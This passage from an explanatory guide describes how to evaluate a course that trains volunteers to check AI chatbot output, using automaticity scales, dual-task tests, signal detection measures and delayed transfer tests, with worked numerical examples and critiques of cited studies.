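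People may not be able to report accurately what they do without thinking. Gardner and Tang (2013), in *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, had 20 students think aloud while answering two kinds of habit questionnaire about snacking, commuting and drinking. About 10% of the answers revealed a problem, such as misreading the question or lacking confidence in reporting automaticity. The statement about not having to remember caused problems in 15 of 80 answers, while the one about not thinking caused a problem in only one. Behavioural evidence also gives some support for self-reports. *Habit-formation strategies enhance long-term outcomes of a self-compassionate touch micropractice* cites research linking scores on the scale to a laboratory test in which people kept responding to a cue after its reward had lost its value.

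A high score can also come from something other than habit. Gardner, Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the four statements probably don't distinguish habit from other automatic behaviour, such as following an if-then plan. A volunteer who made such a plan last week might score highly before repetition has had much effect.

### Does it survive a second task?

A dual-task test can show whether checking has become automatic without relying on what people notice about themselves. An automatic process needs little attention, so a second task should hardly disturb it. The manager could have volunteers prepare leaflets in silence and then prepare similar ones while counting the high tones in a stream of sounds.

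In an invented example, an untrained volunteer opens the website for 12 of 20 dates in silence and 4 of 20 while counting tones. After training, she opens it for 18 in silence and 17 while counting. Her dual-task cost, the drop caused by the second task, falls from 40 percentage points to 5. The manager should separately score how many wrong dates she catches. If she still opens the page while counting but misses half of the errors on it, she has learned to start the check automatically but still needs attention to carry it out. He also has to score the counting, because she could keep checking by ignoring the tones.

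If performance drops only slightly when people do a second task at the same time, that does not prove the check has become automatic. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* lists other ways training can remove the drop, such as making people faster at choosing a response. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* reviews the possibility that people may also get better at combining two particular tasks by practising them together. The manager should therefore keep the tones out of the training.

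A test can also miss interference from a second task. *Imagine to automatize* found no significant interference before practice on a movement sequence, presumably because the second task's tones accompanied only 2.5–7.5% of responses. The second task therefore has to keep the volunteer busy when she should be starting a check.

Volunteers will realise during the counting session that they are being tested, so it should come last. *Bimanual Coordination Learning with Different Augmented Feedback Modalities and Information Types* describes a similar order for a movement skill. People practised for three days, took an unexpected test without feedback, repeated it the next day, and then performed the movement while counting. For a checking habit, the manager would need to leave weeks between tests.

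No published study appears to have used a dual-task test or the automaticity scale on people checking AI output. The nearest use of the scale may be in *Automatic control of negative emotions*, where participants rated how automatically they rethought upsetting situations to feel better. Such rethinking is a mental routine, like much of checking. The participants' answers to the scale's four statements were consistent with one another.

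Existing questionnaires about AI ask whether people check its output. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) presents a 13-item scale developed in six studies with 1,341 people. In the last study, people with higher scores were better at judging whether a chatbot's statements were true, but the scores accounted for only about 6% of the differences in accuracy. Lau and colleagues argue that frequent practice can make verification more automatic, but they did not test this. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) presents a scale that asks students whether they verify facts in AI text. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection tool, asks people how often they verify claims compared with before they used AI, but its developers have not validated the questions. A person who checks deliberately every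 time, rather than by habit, could score highly on any of these.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

To test judgement, the manager needs outputs he knows to be right or wrong. If he counts only the errors volunteers catch, someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Signal detection theory, long used to evaluate decisions in fields such as medicine, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to prefer one answer.

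For someone checking AI output, a hit is a wrong output that she flags, and a false alarm is a right output that she flags. Let H be the share of wrong outputs flagged and F the share of right ones flagged. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 16% into −1. The measure of discernment, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, is positive when a person is reluctant to flag outputs and negative when they flag them readily.

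Suppose that volunteers flag 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones before training, and 80% and 30% afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.524 |
| d′ | 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.535 | 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366 |
| c | 0.514 | −0.159 |

The trainees catch more errors, but their discernment has fallen slightly. The main change is in their criterion, since they now need less evidence to flag something.

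Simpler measures would not show this. If half the outputs are wrong, volunteers judge 75% of all outputs correctly both before training (60% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones) and after it (80% and 70%). The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is also 50 points both times. But on the bell curve, the rise in false alarms from 10% to 30% is a larger step (0.758) than the rise in hits from 60% to 80% (0.588), so d′ falls.

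Higham warns that a similar subtraction, between people's average ratings of reliable and unreliable content, can make a training course seem to improve discernment when it has only changed people's criteria. AI tools can change people's criteria too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people using different designs of AI decision support were about equally accurate overall, but those who received recommendations required less evidence than those who received hypotheses to consider.

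More suspicion can still be worthwhile. In 1,000 real outputs of which 20 are wrong, the trained volunteers would catch 16 errors instead of 12, but would flag 294 sound outputs instead of 98. If each false alarm takes three minutes to resolve, the 196 extra ones take 588 minutes, or 147 minutes for each extra error caught. That is worth the time when checking a deadline on 500 leaflets, but not when checking a café's opening hours. But a manager who wants only this result could tell people to flag more, which is cheaper than a course.

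### Designing the judgement test

A fair test needs many items. If one volunteer judged 20 wrong and 20 right outputs before training and as many afterwards, chance alone could shift the measured change in d′ by about 1.3 in either direction. The drop of 0.17 in the example is well within that range. Pooling the answers of many volunteers helps, but the manager then learns about the group, not about any one person.

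Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, recommend equal numbers of the two kinds of item, a comparison group and a separate record of "inconclusive" answers. Their experiment with fingerprints shows why false alarms matter. Experts were only slightly better than untrained novices at recognising matching pairs (77% compared with 70%), but they wrongly declared a match for far fewer of the non-matching pairs (12% compared with 52%). The pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the novices.

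The formula fails when someone flags all or none of the items of one kind, because z is then infinite. One correction that Robson and colleagues describe replaces a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items of that kind. Someone who catches 10 errors out of 10 gets a rate of 95%.

The formula also assumes that the evidence for wrong and right outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. To avoid this assumption, the manager can ask volunteers how sure they are that each output is wrong, for example on a 12-point scale. He then calculates how often a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. This number is the area under the ROC curve, a graph of hits against false alarms at every criterion. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1.

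In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) used signal detection to evaluate a real course. They showed 32 US intelligence analysts 40 images, gave them a 30-minute lesson on the marks AI leaves in pictures, and then showed them 40 more. Half the images were real photographs. One group saw set A before the lesson and set B after, and the other group saw them in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for learning.

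According to the published model, accuracy rose from about 72% to 73% in one group and from about 68% to 78% in the other, an average gain of about 5.5 percentage points. The headline gain of 9 points appears to be a mistake. It is the difference between the two groups' gains, and it mainly reflects one set being easier. Averaging the groups also gives a gain of about 3 points for real photographs and 8 for AI-generated images, so the claim that most of the improvement came from real photographs is affected by the same error.

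The signal detection analysis avoids this problem because it averages over both orders. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by only −0.12, which may be due to chance. The lesson seems to have improved discernment, unlike some earlier courses that Kamali and colleagues review, which helped people spot fake faces but made them doubt more real ones. However, every analyst took the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from practising on the first 40 images. The experiment took 90 minutes, so it did not test how long the improvement lasts.

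Researchers have also used signal detection to settle a dispute about "inoculation", which exposes people to weakened forms of manipulation so that they recognise it later. An early re-analysis of a few studies suggested that inoculation games had only made players more suspicious of all news. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this a direct rebuttal of the earlier finding and quotes the researchers' conclusion that the training did not create a bias towards distrust. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but none of this shows that inoculation helps people check a chatbot's answers.

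### Does it last and transfer?

Volunteers may do well on the day of the course and forget it within a week, or they may learn about election dates and do no better with anything else. Trattner proposes a way to test for both in people who verify claims with an AI tool. He defines two quantities, which in simplified form are:

ETE(c, k) = average of [Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)]

TRC(c) = average of [Y_now(c, with tool) − Y_now(c, without tool)]

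The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) compares two kinds of practice. It is people's later accuracy on new claims without the AI after one kind, minus what that accuracy would have been after the other. Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is people's accuracy on new claims with the AI soon after a given kind of practice, minus their accuracy without it. Nobody can judge the same claim under both conditions, so researchers have to compare randomly assigned people or trials.

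The word "cost" is misleading, as Trattner acknowledges. TRC measures how much the tool helps at that moment, so a calculator would have a large TRC even for someone whose arithmetic had never declined. TRC can be negative if the tool gives bad advice.

Trattner illustrates the two quantities with a hypothetical case. One group practises with the AI, a second practises checking alone, and a third does an unrelated activity. Later, without the AI, the first two groups judge 70% of new claims correctly and the third judges 60% correctly. The group that practised with the AI does 20 points better with it than without it.

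Practice with the AI has an ETE of +10 points compared with the unrelated activity, and zero compared with unaided practice. An evaluator could therefore correctly report that practice with the AI taught people something, and also that the AI added nothing lasting. A company deciding whether to offer any training needs the first comparison, and a school deciding whether to replace ordinary practice with AI needs the second.

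Trattner calls the result of the second comparison "verification on loan". The tool adds 20 points to people's accuracy while they have it, but their later unaided accuracy is equivalent to that of people who practised without it. The term applies only in comparison with a named alternative, here practice without the tool, because these people did learn more than those who had no extra practice. If their later accuracy had been 62%, they would have fallen behind the unaided group, but the evaluator would still need a comparable measurement from before the practice to show that they had lost a skill.

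The full design has four groups, with people assigned at random:

- One group sees the AI's verdict and explanation before making a judgement.
- Another sees the evidence, makes a judgement, and then sees the same verdict and explanation.
- A third checks similar claims without AI, using the same other resources.
- The last spends the same amount of time on an unrelated activity.

Everyone judges some claims before the practice. Soon afterwards, the two AI groups judge new claims, with the tool switched on for a random selection, and the results give the TRC. After 7 to 14 days, all four groups judge more new claims without AI, and those results give the ETE. Some of these later claims should resemble the practised ones, and others should come from different subjects but call for the same strategy. For example, a volunteer who practised on registration deadlines might get a claim about polling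 hours and then one about a medicine.

If the aim is to teach people to detect the AI's errors, some of its advice must be wrong, because an assistant that is always right would reward people for copying it. The researchers should record responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the delayed test for a course on checking chatbots, the volunteers should still receive chatbot answers, because they have learned to judge these, but they should not have an AI checker to judge the answers for them.

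The short test soon after practice could itself teach people something and change the later result. Trattner suggests giving it to only a random part of each group. This makes the study larger, so a small organisation could reasonably skip the test and measure only the ETE.

Nobody has validated the categories in Trattner's proposed framework. He illustrates it with a study of 552 US adults, of whom 474 returned after a median of eight days to judge 16 new health claims. On an earlier test, the two AI groups had scored 19 and 28 points higher with the tool than without it. But everyone had used the tool for the first four claims and worked without it on the last four, so tiredness or practice could have affected the gap. The AI's advice was also always correct, and there was no group without extra practice. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone's ability to verify claims depended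 on having the tool.

### Results that mislead

A survey at the end of the course is the easiest evaluation but one of the least informative. The Turkish pupils who practised with open chat did worse on their exam without realising it, and the volunteers may misjudge their progress too. The manager can use a survey to learn whether they found the course clear or would come to another session.

Testing people on the examples they practised is another mistake, because they may remember the answers. Kamali and colleagues sensibly repeated their analysis without five images that had appeared in the lesson. The manager should write two sets of new leaflets for the test. Half of the volunteers should see the first set before the course and the second set after it, and the other half should see them in the opposite order. He then averages the two groups' gains.

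If volunteers always have an AI checker during the test, a high score may reflect the checker's accuracy rather than the volunteers' skill. A volunteer who copies a tool that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without judging anything. The manager therefore also has to test volunteers without the tool, using practice material so that no real leaflet goes out with an error they missed.

Evaluators also often mistake a statistically non-significant difference for no difference. In Trattner's illustration, the group that saw the evidence first later had 21% lower odds of a correct answer than the group that saw the verdict first. The 95% confidence interval ran from 38% lower to 0.2% higher, and the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 limit. This result doesn't show that the order makes no difference, because the data are compatible with a sizeable one.

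To claim that two courses work equally well, the manager has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, such as five percentage points either way. The 90% confidence interval for the difference must then lie entirely within those limits. An interval from −2 to +3 points would support the claim, but one from −9 to +5 would be inconclusive. Trattner applied five-point limits to his own comparison and could not establish that the two groups were equivalent.

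People who drop out can also distort the result. Suppose that 60 of 100 trained volunteers return for the delayed test and average 70%. If the 40 who stayed away would have averaged 55%, the average for all 100 would have been 64%. The manager can compare the earlier scores of those who returned and those who didn't, but similar scores would not prove that the missing volunteers had remembered as much.

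Finally, the chatbot may change between the two tests. If a new model makes fewer mistakes, or more obvious ones, volunteers could seem to have improved without learning anything. The manager can prevent this by saving outputs before the course and drawing both tests from them. He would need to add some outputs from the new model to find out whether the volunteers can catch its mistakes too.
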